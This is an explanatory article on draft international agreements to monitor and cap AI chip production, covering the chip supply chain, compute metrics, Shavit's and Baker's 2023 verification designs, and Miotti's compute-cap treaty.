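# Draft international AI agreements that would monitor chip production

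## How AI chips are made and what a treaty could monitor

Since 2023 researchers and campaign groups have drafted international agreements that would set common rules for making AI chips, though no government has adopted any of them. An AI chip is a processor designed mainly to train or run AI models, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Some drafts would have governments report what their chip factories produce. Others would send international inspectors into the factories or cap output. Most of the drafters want to stop anyone from building an AI system that could cause a catastrophe, and they focus on chips because a large model needs so many.

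The drafts differ mainly in which facilities inspectors may enter, which chips the rules apply to (the "covered chips"), and what the treaty body may do about a state that cheats. One draft counts connected clusters of chips instead. The treaty body is the international organization that receives reports and rules on violations. The differences between the drafts are hard to understand without some knowledge of the chip industry.

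### From design to server

To design a chip, engineers write down what the processor should do, model its circuits in software, and turn the model into a physical layout. This takes a year or longer for a leading AI chip, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). The leading designers are the American companies Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, and the main Chinese designer is Huawei. Most designers don't own a factory, so they send the layout files to a fab, a plant that makes chips on silicon wafers. Engineers design each layout for one fab's manufacturing process, so a designer cannot simply send the same files to a competing fab.

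The fab coats a silicon disc, or wafer, usually 300 millimeters wide, with a light-sensitive chemical, shines ultraviolet light on it through a patterned mask, and etches away part of the material underneath. Machines repeat this with variations over hundreds of steps, until the wafer carries rows of identical circuits. The research group Epoch AI reports in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) that one manufacturer, TSMC, makes nearly all of the world's AI chips. TSMC does most of its work in Taiwan and depends on a single Dutch company, ASML, for the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest patterns.

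AI chips are a minority of what advanced fabs make, which complicates inspection. Epoch AI estimates that the four big American designers of AI chips took only about 12 percent of the most advanced logic wafers in 2025. Logic is the part of a chip that calculates. Phones, PCs and networking gear used much of the rest. The website If Anyone Builds It, companion to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, includes a draft treaty with explanatory notes. According to the notes, the problem is manageable because AI chips can be recognized by their large, fast memory and their specialized circuits for multiplying matrices. The notes also say that most AI chips are made with versions of TSMC's five-nanometer process, which probably only two or three plants support. But Google's TPUv7 and AMD's MI350 use a three-nanometer process, and Nvidia's Rubin generation is moving to one too, so a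 treaty that listed plants by name would need regular amendment.

The fast memory comes from other factories. A processor can calculate only as quickly as data reaches it, so memory makers stack memory dies (single pieces of silicon) and wire them together to make high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of it. By the end of 2025, it accounted for about two-thirds of the component cost of leading AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Unlike logic wafers, HBM goes almost entirely into AI hardware, so counting it is a good way to monitor AI chip production. Nvidia's B300 chip carries 288 gigabytes, so 288 million gigabytes of HBM can go into at most a million B300s, even if the fab's own records are wrong. Epoch AI uses a similar method to estimate Huawei's output from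 its memory supply.

Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory into one finished part. TSMC's method, called CoWoS, sets them side by side on a thin, densely wired slab of silicon. Industry estimates used by Epoch AI put TSMC's CoWoS capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later. A chip's logic is fabricated roughly 16 weeks before the chip ships, and packaging happens roughly 8 weeks before. An inspector on the packaging line would therefore have less warning than one in the fab, but could recognize the product more easily, because packaging is the first stage at which it looks like an AI chip.

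After fabrication, a plant cuts the wafer into dies and tests each one, and after packaging it tests the finished part at extreme temperatures and voltages. *Pax Silica*, from the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, places the chip industry's packaging and testing mainly in China, Malaysia, Vietnam, the Philippines, Singapore and Mexico. For leading AI chips, more of this work is done in Taiwan, where TSMC does the packaging and firms such as ASE and King Yuan Electronics do testing. Testing matters to a treaty because it is the only step that shows how many working chips a wafer yielded. A manufacturer could hide output by recording working chips as defective, and an inspector who had only wafer counts would struggle to dispute the claim.

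Finally, contract manufacturers mount the chips on boards, install the boards in servers and put the servers in racks. One current Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs. Taiwanese firms such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron do much of this work. After server assembly, the chips are dispersed among their buyers.

China is building a second AI chip supply chain because American and allied export controls cut it off from EUV machines and much foreign memory. Huawei designs the Ascend chips, the Shanghai foundry SMIC fabricates their logic, and CXMT and the smaller XMC are beginning to make HBM. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Memory is the main limit on Huawei's output. Only about 240,000 of its 1.5 million chips would use Chinese-made HBM, and most of the others would use stockpiled foreign HBM or none at all. Half of the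 total, 750,000 chips, probably carry a slower type of memory, so a treaty that identifies AI chips by their HBM could miss them.

The Chinese supply chain is also narrow. The market researcher TrendForce names Huawei, Cambricon, Biren, Alibaba and Baidu among the designers that depend on the same SMIC process for their high-end products. In what it called a conservative estimate, the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC would have advanced capacity of 60,000 wafers a month in 2026.

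### Units of computing power

Huawei makes about a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia, but they provide less than 4 percent as much total computing power because each Nvidia chip is much more powerful. A treaty that counted only chips would greatly understate the gap in computing power, so most proposals use some measure of computing capacity.

The basic unit of computing work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Total FLOP measures the size of a job, such as training a model, and FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. Nvidia's H100 was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists its speed as 1,979 trillion FLOP per second on 8-bit numbers. Analysts often compare other chips to it using H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database calculates by dividing a chip's 8-bit speed by the H100's. Huawei's Ascend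 950DT performs about 1,000 trillion FLOP per second, so it counts as roughly half an H100.

American export rules use a different measure, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it operates on. At 8 bits, the H100 has a TPP of 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, and the Ascend 950 series has a TPP of 1,000 × 8, or 8,000. The rules multiply by length because most chips run about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long. At 4 bits, the Ascend 950 series reaches 2,000 trillion operations per second, so its TPP is still 8,000.

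Total processing performance (TPP) multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of its arithmetic, but this correction does not always work. Nvidia tuned the B300 for 4-bit arithmetic, where it reaches 13,500 trillion operations a second. That gives it a TPP of 54,000, or 3.4 times the H100's. Epoch AI's sales table uses 8-bit speed instead, which makes each B300 equal to about 2.5 H100s. A cap of one million H100-equivalents would therefore allow fewer than 300,000 B300s by TPP and about 400,000 by 8-bit speed. A treaty would have to specify which measure applies, or manufacturers would choose the one that suited them.

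Training large models takes a lot of hardware. The largest training run Epoch AI listed in mid-2026, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At full 8-bit speed, that would take a single H100 about 8,000 years, or a hundred thousand of them about a month. In practice it would take longer, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

### Why drafters start at the factory

Anyone who wants to train a frontier model therefore needs very large numbers of chips, which only a few companies make. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU*, published by the Existential Risk Observatory. They count only a handful of fabs, packaging plants, HBM producers and EUV suppliers worldwide, and conclude that governments could track every new AI chip and, if tracking failed, could stop production altogether. The notes on *If Anyone Builds It* make a similar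 case, adding that the supply chain would be hard to copy in secret. They suggest starting the monitoring with HBM production, logic fabrication and the later steps, along with EUV machines.

Finding the chips after production is much harder. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data on 20.2 million AI chips. Epoch used public sources to trace 15.7 million of these to an owner, but its catalog of large data centers, which is based on permits, company documents and satellite images, accounts for only 15 percent of the total. The catalog covers only the biggest sites, so a determined search would find more, but smaller sites are harder to detect. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment, while 100 fit in a 12-meter container with nothing unusual on the outside.

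Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, about a third of the country's total. The range is wide because Epoch AI has to reconstruct much of the trade from indictments and press reports. Counting chips as they leave the packaging line would give monitors a firm starting number, which would help them notice that chips were missing but not find out where they went.

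### Declaring, monitoring, capping

A treaty can include three kinds of measures for chip factories, which the texts do not always distinguish. A duty to declare requires a state to report its factories and their output. Monitoring lets outsiders check that report through visits, cameras or supplier records. A production cap limits how many chips a state may make in a given period. Declarations take the least effort, and American export rules already require factories to report some of their orders. The first designs for tracking chips from the factory onwards, in 2023, were mostly about monitoring. A cap is of little use without monitoring, and so is an outright ban, because inspectors would still have to confirm that the old factories had closed or were making only other kinds of chips, according to the notes on *If Anyone Builds It*.

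These rules all apply to new chips. Chips already in data centers need separate treatment, usually a declaration when a state joins. Epoch AI estimates that roughly 20 million AI chips had shipped by the end of 2025. Its sales table shows about 7.7 million in the first nine months of that year, a rate of about ten million a year. The rate has been higher in 2026, with Google's partner Broadcom shipping about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page.

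The yearly flow of new chips is even larger relative to the existing stock when measured in computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the cumulative world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch expects 23 million from Nvidia alone in 2026.

The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the latest twelve months always account for about 60 percent of all the computing power made so far. A treaty that began monitoring factories tomorrow would therefore cover about 60 percent of the world's AI computing power after one year and 84 percent after two, even if it never located any older chips. Limiting production would slow this growth in coverage, and the stricter the limit, the longer the unmonitored older chips would remain a large share of the total. If the treaty froze output at its first-day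 level, chips made under it would be a little under half the total after one year and about 65 percent after two.

Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading AI chip and the last frontier model trained on it. Chips keep working after that, but how long they last is disputed. Epoch's count of chips does not subtract retired ones, on the reasoning that retirements are small compared with growth. Four years is a reasonable guide for a treaty aimed only at the largest training runs, but one that also covers smaller runs has to track older chips.

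### The vocabulary of inspection

The drafters borrow most of their terms from arms control, where each has a history.

| Term | Meaning for AI chips | Arms-control example |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty body | The organization that receives reports, inspects and rules on violations | The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, in The Hague |
| Declaration | A state's formal report of its factories, chips or output | The Chemical Weapons Convention gives new members 30 days to declare their weapons and production plants |
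| Routine inspection | A scheduled or regular visit to a declared site | International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit declared uranium enrichment plants |
| Challenge inspection | A short-notice visit to a site under suspicion | Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention may request one; none did in its first 25 years |
| National technical means | A state's own intelligence tools, such as satellites | The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty forbade each side to interfere with the other's |
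| Chain of custody | An unbroken record of who holds a chip, from factory to data center | New START (2010) gave each American and Russian strategic missile an identification number and required notice of its movements |
| Diversion | Moving chips out of the declared and monitored channel | In 1990 Iraq began a crash program to take bomb material from reactor fuel under international safeguards |
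| Production cap | A limit on how many AI chips a state may make in a period | The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state acquire at most one tonne a year of the most dangerous agents, for research and protection |
| Breakout | Leaving or breaking the agreement and racing to the banned result before others respond | North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear device in 2006 |

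The closest precedent for monitoring a factory is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. American inspectors lived beside the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk and checked every outgoing vehicle large enough to hold a banned missile. This was necessary because the plant still made a permitted missile whose first stage looked much like that of the banned one. Inspectors at a chip plant would also have to tell covered products from similar legal ones, and chips are small enough to leave in a carton.

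## Counting chips from the factory onwards: two designs of 2023

In the spring of 2023, two researchers worked out how a treaty body could follow AI chips from the fab to their owners. Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a system that would let governments check each other's AI training runs. Mauricio Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, studied how well nuclear inspectors' methods would work for chips. Neither paper drafted a treaty or proposed a production cap, but both approaches require an accurate count of the world's AI chips, because inspectors can't judge what a company does with its chips until they know how many it has.

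### A directory of chips and their owners

A data center training a forbidden model looks the same from the outside as one training a permitted model. Shavit, then at Harvard, concluded that a treaty on training would need evidence from the chips themselves. Each chip would record traces of its activity, its owner would keep records that explain the traces, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips. A company could evade these inspections by acquiring chips the inspectors didn't know about, so Shavit also proposes a directory of every data-center AI chip and its owner.

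The directory begins at the fab, where monitors count the AI chips it produces. The wafers then go to other plants for cutting and packaging. Each holder is responsible for them in turn, so if a crate disappears, the treaty body knows whom to ask. When a finished chip reaches its buyer, the body records the chip's unique number and the buyer's name, and the entry must be updated whenever someone resells or breaks the chip. Shavit would give this job to an international consortium of governments, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear plants for its members. The few data-center chips that individuals buy could be exempt.

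Counting chips at the fab works only if the monitors know every fab. Shavit estimated in 2023 that fewer than two dozen fabs could make chips at 14 nanometers or smaller, and expected governments to notice a new one from its purchases of lithography machines. Shavit says little about what monitors would do inside the fab, beyond suggesting continuous video of key machines, an idea taken from Baker. Detailed proposals for wafer accounting appeared only in the verification studies of 2024 and 2025.

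Each chip also needs a number that its owner cannot change. Makers often burn a serial number into the chip, which an inspector can read on the chip or through software. An inspector who only counts boxes is much easier to fool. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes an American case from March 2026, in which the authorities arrested a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer and two colleagues. They allege that the group diverted servers with Nvidia chips to China and passed audits with faked documents and dummy equipment. Dummy equipment has no chip that can report the right number, but a forged chip might report it unless the number is tied to something a forger can't copy. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that Nvidia already fuses secret keys into the H100 at manufacture, and a chip can use such a key to prove its identity.

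Shavit assumes that a government that physically attacks a chip will leave damage an inspector can see, especially if manufacturers add packaging that shows interference. Shavit does not expect chips to withstand a determined government, since hardware engineers generally accept that anyone with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's security features. Ansari, writing three years later, recommends the same standard for treaty hardware and compares it with the way the IAEA works.

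However, a visual check would not reveal a flaw that the chip designer had included on purpose, such as a secret way for a government and its national chip company to switch off the logging. As a partial remedy, Shavit proposes that designers publish the design of the part of the chip that checks its firmware (its built-in control software), so that other governments can examine it. By 2023, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD had agreed to adopt one such open design, called Caliptra.

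In an inspection, the treaty body picks a serial number from the directory and asks the owner to produce that chip. If the number matches, the owner has not secretly resold the chip. The inspector then reads the chip's log and looks for signs of tampering. An owner who does not want foreign inspectors in the data center could remove the storage drives and send the server to a neutral site.

### How many chips to check

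Suppose a fraction f of the chips in the directory is missing, because the owners have sold them or moved them somewhere secret. One randomly chosen chip will be present with probability 1 − f, so n random checks will all find their chip present with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one missing chip is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1 percent of the chips are missing, 100 checks find at least one missing chip 63 percent of the time, and 300 checks find one about 95 percent of the time. Reaching 99 percent takes 459 checks.

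The formula does not include the size of the stock, so 300 checks work as well for 10 million chips as for 100,000 if the same percentage is missing. But a forbidden training run requires a certain number of chips, not a certain percentage of the stock. Ten thousand missing chips are 1 percent of a stock of one million but only 0.05 percent of a stock of 20 million. In the larger stock, inspectors would need about 6,000 checks for the same 95 percent chance of detection.

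One missing chip is weak evidence of cheating, since honest owners also lose and break chips. If 0.5 percent of chips had been lost in ordinary ways and not reported, a check of 300 would find at least one missing about 78 percent of the time, even if nobody had cheated. Inspectors would have to either compare the rate of missing chips with a normal rate, which takes a larger sample, or require owners to report every loss promptly. Shavit expects the treaty body to open an investigation when one owner loses a large number of chips.

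The sampling cannot find a chip that was never in the directory. If a fab secretly made 50,000 chips and shipped them to a hidden site, every chip in the directory would still be where its owner says it is, so f would be zero, and P would be zero however many checks the inspectors made. The same is true of chips from an unknown fab and chips sold before the directory existed. Shavit's fallback for these is to find the data centers by other signs and inspect them. Sampling can confirm that owners have kept the chips they declared, but inspectors need the count at the factory to know that the directory is complete.

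### Catching a forbidden training run

A company might also keep every chip where the directory lists it and still use the chips for a forbidden training run. To catch this, the firmware would freeze each chip at random moments and take a digital fingerprint of the model weights in its memory, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Shavit suggests one snapshot every ten days on average. The random timing would stop the owner from swapping in harmless weights beforehand. The owner would later have to supply training records that account for each fingerprint, and inspectors would test the records by repeating short stretches of the training on computers that both sides trust.

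The same formula applies here, with f standing for the share of chips that carry evidence of the run. Take a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Shavit assumes an H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly its speed on 16-bit numbers, so the run takes 1.47 million chip-days, or 49,000 chips for 30 days. If the world has 10 million such chips, 0.49 percent of them took part. If chips take a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95 percent of those that took part will have at least one from that month, so f is 0.47 percent. For a 90 percent chance of finding one, inspectors must check about 494 chips a month, or 6,000 a year.

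Shavit repeats the calculation for real and projected models:

| Training run | Size in FLOP | H100s needed for one year | Checks a year, 100,000 chips in stock | Checks a year, 10 million chips in stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.14 × 10²³ | 10 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| PaLM (2022) | 2.56 × 10²⁴ | 82 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Projected, 280 billion weights | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 314 | 771 | 77,200 |
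| Projected, 1 trillion weights | 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 4,030 | 60 | 6,020 |

For a 90 percent chance of catching a forbidden run, the number of checks needed each year is about 2.4 times the number of chips in the stock, divided by the number of chips the run would occupy for a year. More checks are therefore needed as the industry sells more chips, and fewer if the forbidden run is larger. Catching runs the size of GPT-3 in a world of 10 million chips would mean examining about a quarter of the chips every year.

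A cheater gains little by using fewer chips for longer. Inspectors are less likely to check one of those chips in a given month, but the run lasts through more months of checks. Shavit finds that stretching a run a hundredfold lowers the chance of detection by less than 5 percent. Using more chips for a shorter time doesn't help either, because the total number of snapshots stays the same. Pooling chips across companies is a more serious threat. If a government makes ten companies each lend a few chips, an audit of any one company will probably miss the run, so inspectors would have to treat all the world's chips as a single stock.

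Shavit estimated that this would take about 232 inspectors, each doing 1,000 checks a year, for a total of about 232,000. The IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021. Shavit's estimate assumes 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, and a goal of a 90 percent chance of catching any run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days of its end.

The estimate has held up well. Shavit assumed the equivalent of 30 million H100s, and Epoch AI's count and its forecast for Nvidia together imply at least 38 million by the end of 2026. With 38 million, Shavit's formula gives about 290,000 checks a year to catch a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, which would take 290 inspectors. Grok 4's run, the largest that Epoch AI lists, was fifty times bigger. Catching a run of that size would take about 5,800 checks a year, or six inspectors.

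The logging has problems that more inspectors would not solve. Companies also use AI chips for climate models and other scientific work, and Shavit knows of no reliable way for a chip to distinguish this work from AI training. Some chips would have to be exempt, so the guarantee would cover only the chips that the owner let inspectors monitor. The method for testing training records was also unproven. Researchers had already forged records that passed earlier versions of the test, and Shavit left a secure version to future work. In 2026 Ansari still rated the method as needing research and development. Ansari classes chip registries as "near-term", meaning that they need engineering but no new science, and physical inspection as already deployable. Governments could therefore start the directory and the serial-number checks without the logs. This would show them where the chips were, but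 very little about how they were being used.

### Baker's inspection plan

Baker, then at Stanford, did the research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team. Most of the paper is a history of nuclear inspection, but an appendix applies that history to AI chips in more detail than Shavit gives. The appendix is meant to show that inspectors could verify a count of AI chips mainly with methods that states have already accepted for nuclear weapons. Baker stresses that it is not a policy suggestion.

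Baker's hypothetical treaty gives states three obligations. They must ensure that the most advanced AI chips on their territory keep certain built-in features, including a unique identifier. They must also tell an international organization these chips' locations, specifications and identifiers, and report the machines that make them. Finally, they may keep data-center chips only in factories, data centers, storage sites and plants that destroy old chips, or, for a limited time, in transit between these places. Baker says exactly which chips to cover is an open question. The paper deals only with verification, so it does not discuss penalties.

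Reporting chip-making machines goes beyond Shavit's directory. If inspectors know how many machines a state has and how fast they run, they can estimate the most chips that state could have made, and a false report of output has to be consistent with that estimate.

The plan aims to detect two violations: large numbers of chips at undeclared places, and large numbers at declared places without the required features. It tolerates small leaks. Baker goes through the ways a state or company might cheat and lists countermeasures for each:

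| Way of cheating | How inspectors would detect it |
|---|---|
| A declared fab reports too little output | Instruments on the machines or their power supply, records of material purchases, permanent monitors at the gates |
| A declared fab hides extra machines | Searches, checks of the building against its plans, purchase records, gate monitors |
| A state builds a secret fab | Satellites and other national technical means, suppliers' sales records, challenge inspections |
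| An owner removes chips from a declared site | Random checks by unique identifier, video cameras |
| Someone diverts chips on the road | Cameras and GPS devices on vehicles, later random checks at declared sites |
| An owner only pretends to destroy old chips | Inspectors and cameras at the destruction, or a compulsory storage period until the chips are obsolete |
| An owner runs a secret data center | Satellites, purchase records for data-center equipment, challenge inspections |
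| An owner hides extra chips in a declared data center | Chip counts, checks of floor plans, searches of items leaving the rooms |
| An owner disables a chip's required features | Random physical examination, video cameras |

The gate monitors are modelled on those at the Votkinsk missile plant, where the 1987 treaty allowed 30. At a chip fab they would look for undeclared chips going out and for chip-making machines or their parts coming in. The machines are much harder to hide than chips, so searches of incoming goods are probably more reliable than searches of outgoing ones.

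A chip owner could evade the random checks by saying that a requested chip had left for another site the day before. In a footnote, Baker suggests closing this loophole by making every site hold its chips for a minimum period between receiving them and shipping them on, so that inspectors always have a stable list to choose from.

Baker counts at least five layers of detection against hidden chips and three against tampering, and judges that some of them could catch any given attempt at least 90 percent of the time. The layers are not fully independent, however. The machine instruments, floor-plan checks, cameras and gate monitors all operate on one site under one government, which would probably obstruct all of them at once if it decided to obstruct them. Purchase records and satellites depend much less on the host government. Baker also points out that a treaty with many members must establish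 who cheated as well as whether anyone did, and would add security rules along the supply chain so that a state could not easily blame thieves.

### What the inspections would cost

Baker compares the burden with that of nuclear inspections on three measures and calls all the results extremely rough. One measure is the number of visits. The IAEA made 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020. The world then had between 100 and 1,000 large data centers, only some of which held advanced AI chips, so Baker sees plenty of room for growth before visits outnumber the IAEA's.

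Baker calculates the number of chips to inspect with a formula almost the same as Shavit's. If a serious violation takes between 10,000 and 100,000 chips working for a year, and the world has 2.5 billion AI chips, a deliberately enormous figure, inspectors would need to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year for a 90 percent chance of detection. Baker puts the IAEA's yearly work at 25,000 seals and roughly 140,000 other items. With the 20.2 million AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten use, the same formula gives at most about 4,700 checks a year.

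The third measure is lost production. Baker estimates that stopping work at nuclear plants for some inspections costs the world economy about 0.002 percent of its output. Baker assumes that examining one AI chip puts 100 chips out of use for a day and, very cautiously, that AI chips account for the whole world economy. Under these assumptions the loss is 0.006 percent, three times the nuclear figure.

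This comparison leaves out the fabs. Baker assumes that inspectors can verify a fab's output without interrupting production, for example by measuring what goes into and comes out of the machines, and warns that costs could be much higher if they cannot. This is the estimate's most important assumption for a treaty that monitors chip production, and Baker offers no evidence for it. The estimate also excludes the cost of building new features into chips, which Baker leaves to future research.

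Owners would also worry about spies, and Baker answers with nuclear precedents. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, and nearly all states disclose their nuclear energy plants. Under New START, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile under a soft cover that hid their technical details. The IAEA has put cameras near secret centrifuge designs. Baker expects companies and governments to accept inspections of AI chips on similar terms if researchers first develop ways to check a chip without exposing the data on it, work that nobody had finished in 2023.

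### What carries over from nuclear inspection

Baker finds that the strongest inspection system in each type of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure. The evidence is thin, because few states are known to have attempted a serious violation under one of these systems. Detection was also sometimes slow. The United States did not accuse Russia of developing a banned missile until about five years after development began. Baker judges that this was soon enough to deny Russia a substantial strategic advantage. The same delay might be too long for AI chips, since a leading chip is typically used to train frontier models for only about four years.

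The IAEA's older system failed badly, and Baker spends more time on this than on the successes. Under the 1970s agreements, inspectors concentrated on plants that states had declared. In 1991, after the Gulf War, governments discovered that Iraq had been close to building a bomb, partly in buildings next to the declared ones. Iraq's plan to divert reactor fuel failed only because wartime bombing destroyed equipment it needed to turn the uranium into a weapon. As far as Baker can tell, no state has ever diverted enough material for a bomb from a plant under this kind of inspection. States that cheated did so at other sites. Shavit's directory has the same weakness, because its random checks cover only chips that someone has registered.

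Governments responded to Iraq with the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice. But inspectors still need to know where to look. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the IAEA learned of secret facilities mainly from member states' intelligence agencies. A treaty body for chips would probably depend on the same agencies, which share information only when it suits them.

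The IAEA's inspection system improved slowly. The agency could adopt some changes, such as new inspection technology, by majority vote, but wider rights of access needed ratification in each country, which took years, and many states have still not agreed. Baker therefore recommends starting with a limited system for AI chips and writing its legal powers broadly, so that the treaty body can extend inspections when governments become willing. States without nuclear weapons feared that inspections would put their power industries at a commercial disadvantage, and accepted them partly because the nuclear powers volunteered to open their own civilian plants to inspection. The equivalent for chips would be to put Taiwanese and American factories under the same rules as Chinese ones.

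The analogy with nuclear inspections fails in several places. Most seriously, a uranium enrichment plant scatters distinctive particles that inspectors can collect by wiping a cloth over a surface, even after the owners have tried to clean up, while chips leave no such trace. If 10,000 AI chips have been moved out of a warehouse, a challenge inspection that arrives late may find nothing. Inspectors of AI chips may also have to judge what software a machine ran, which nuclear inspectors never had to do. And states negotiated the nuclear treaties after seeing what the weapons did, while some of the dangers of AI are still speculative. Baker therefore expects governments to tolerate less intrusion and expense, at least until the dangers seem more pressing.

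Advanced chips are easier to monitor than nuclear material in one respect, because only a few companies can make them, whereas uranium comes from many places and many countries operate nuclear plants.

### What has changed since 2023

That advantage remains, but an agreement would now also have to cover the supply chain around Huawei and SMIC. When Shavit and Baker wrote, one among the United States and its allies could have covered nearly all the important suppliers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that Chinese fabs would make fewer than half a million chips comparable to Nvidia's H200 that year. That is a small share of world output, but inspectors would need China's consent to count them.

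Other developments have made counting easier. Shavit treated the packaging plants as a weak point because they were less concentrated than the fabs, and wanted every wafer transported to them securely. Packaging for leading AI chips is now concentrated too. Koopmanschap and Barten find no alternative to TSMC's packaging with comparable scale or yield. They also think nobody could build a secret fab for frontier AI chips today, because such a plant is too large and complex, which makes the secret fab line of Baker's table the least urgent.

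Chip ownership has become more concentrated. Shavit assumed that data-center operators, who are used to keeping records, would buy most of the chips. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. A directory could cover most of that computing power by dealing with these five companies. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that sales to many small owners would make the rest much harder to track, and suggests that governments limit such sales and steer small users towards renting cloud computing.

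The assumption that has held up worst concerns old chips. In March 2023 Shavit wrote that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features and some perhaps impossible to locate. Shavit hoped that these chips would matter less as faster ones replaced them, and put the world's whole stock in 2022 at under two million. The 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI could not trace to a particular company are more than twice that 2022 stock. About 1.1 million of them are attributed to China, and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) also counts chips smuggled to China. Documentary evidence alone accounts for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, about a quarter as much computing power as the country had obtained legally or made itself.

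This raises the size of the smallest training run that the system can reliably detect, as Shavit recognized. Anyone with enough unregistered chips can train a model without any risk from random checks. Using Shavit's figure for the speed of an H100, the chips whose smuggling is documented could complete a run the size of Grok 4's in about three weeks if one owner held them all and ran them continuously. But they are scattered among many buyers, few of whom could run them as one cluster.

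Location tracking might help monitors find some of the chips they have lost track of. *The Closing Window* recommends requiring new chips to prove their location before they will work. Ansari describes a method that measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a server at a known place. The answer can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip is nearby. A few dozen servers would be enough, and they would cost less than a million dollars to set up and run for several years. Ansari rates the software version as near-term, and it could run on the H100, which already has the necessary security hardware. However, smugglers would have a strong incentive to keep their chips from answering.

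Shavit urged governments in 2023 to start early, because every month of delay adds chips without the necessary features. The fuller version of the system, with logs that inspectors can trust, still has no working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop built-in controls of this kind, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to carry them. If the companies began now, enough chips would have the controls between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034.

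## Treaty drafts that limit computing power, 2023 to 2025

Shavit and Baker worked out how inspectors could count AI chips, but neither wrote the rules that these counts would help enforce. Between 2023 and 2025, other researchers and campaigners published four main proposals for such rules. All four limit the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI model, but they treat chip factories differently. The earliest puts no requirements on them, while the latest would give each country a production quota.

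### A ban on large training runs

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a 14-article treaty that Miotti drafted with Akash Wasil, modelled partly on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. States would ban the development, transfer, possession and use of any AI system above 10²⁴ FLOP, for civilian or military purposes. Between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would have to show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits. Governments would review the limits in Geneva every year, because Miotti and Wasil expected dangerous AI to need less computing power over time.

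The cap was low even for 2023. Training Google's PaLM in 2022 had taken more than twice the computing power it allowed, so possessing the model would have violated the treaty as soon as it took effect. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times the cap.

The text places no duty on chip factories. It mentions manufacture only in the preamble, where states express support for efforts to "safeguard the production and trade of powerful artificial intelligence hardware". A preamble helps lawyers interpret a treaty but doesn't bind states. The binding rule, in Article V, requires each state to report "the amount and locations of large concentrations of advanced hardware" to international authorities, but gives no figure for a large concentration. The article also requires that the system allow inspectors to check declared sites and find secret ones, though states would negotiate the protocol for outside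 investigators later.

The treaty defines "advanced hardware" as powerful chips that can be used to build a system above the lower threshold, 10²¹ FLOP. The definition has no time limit and no minimum number of chips. At Shavit's figure of 10¹⁵ operations a second, one H100 would cross that threshold in 12 days, and a much slower chip would cross it eventually, so a strict reader could include a good gaming card. The treaty also defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers. Companies do most large-scale training on numbers shorter than 32 bits, and without a conversion rule a developer could argue that a 16-bit run used no FLOP.

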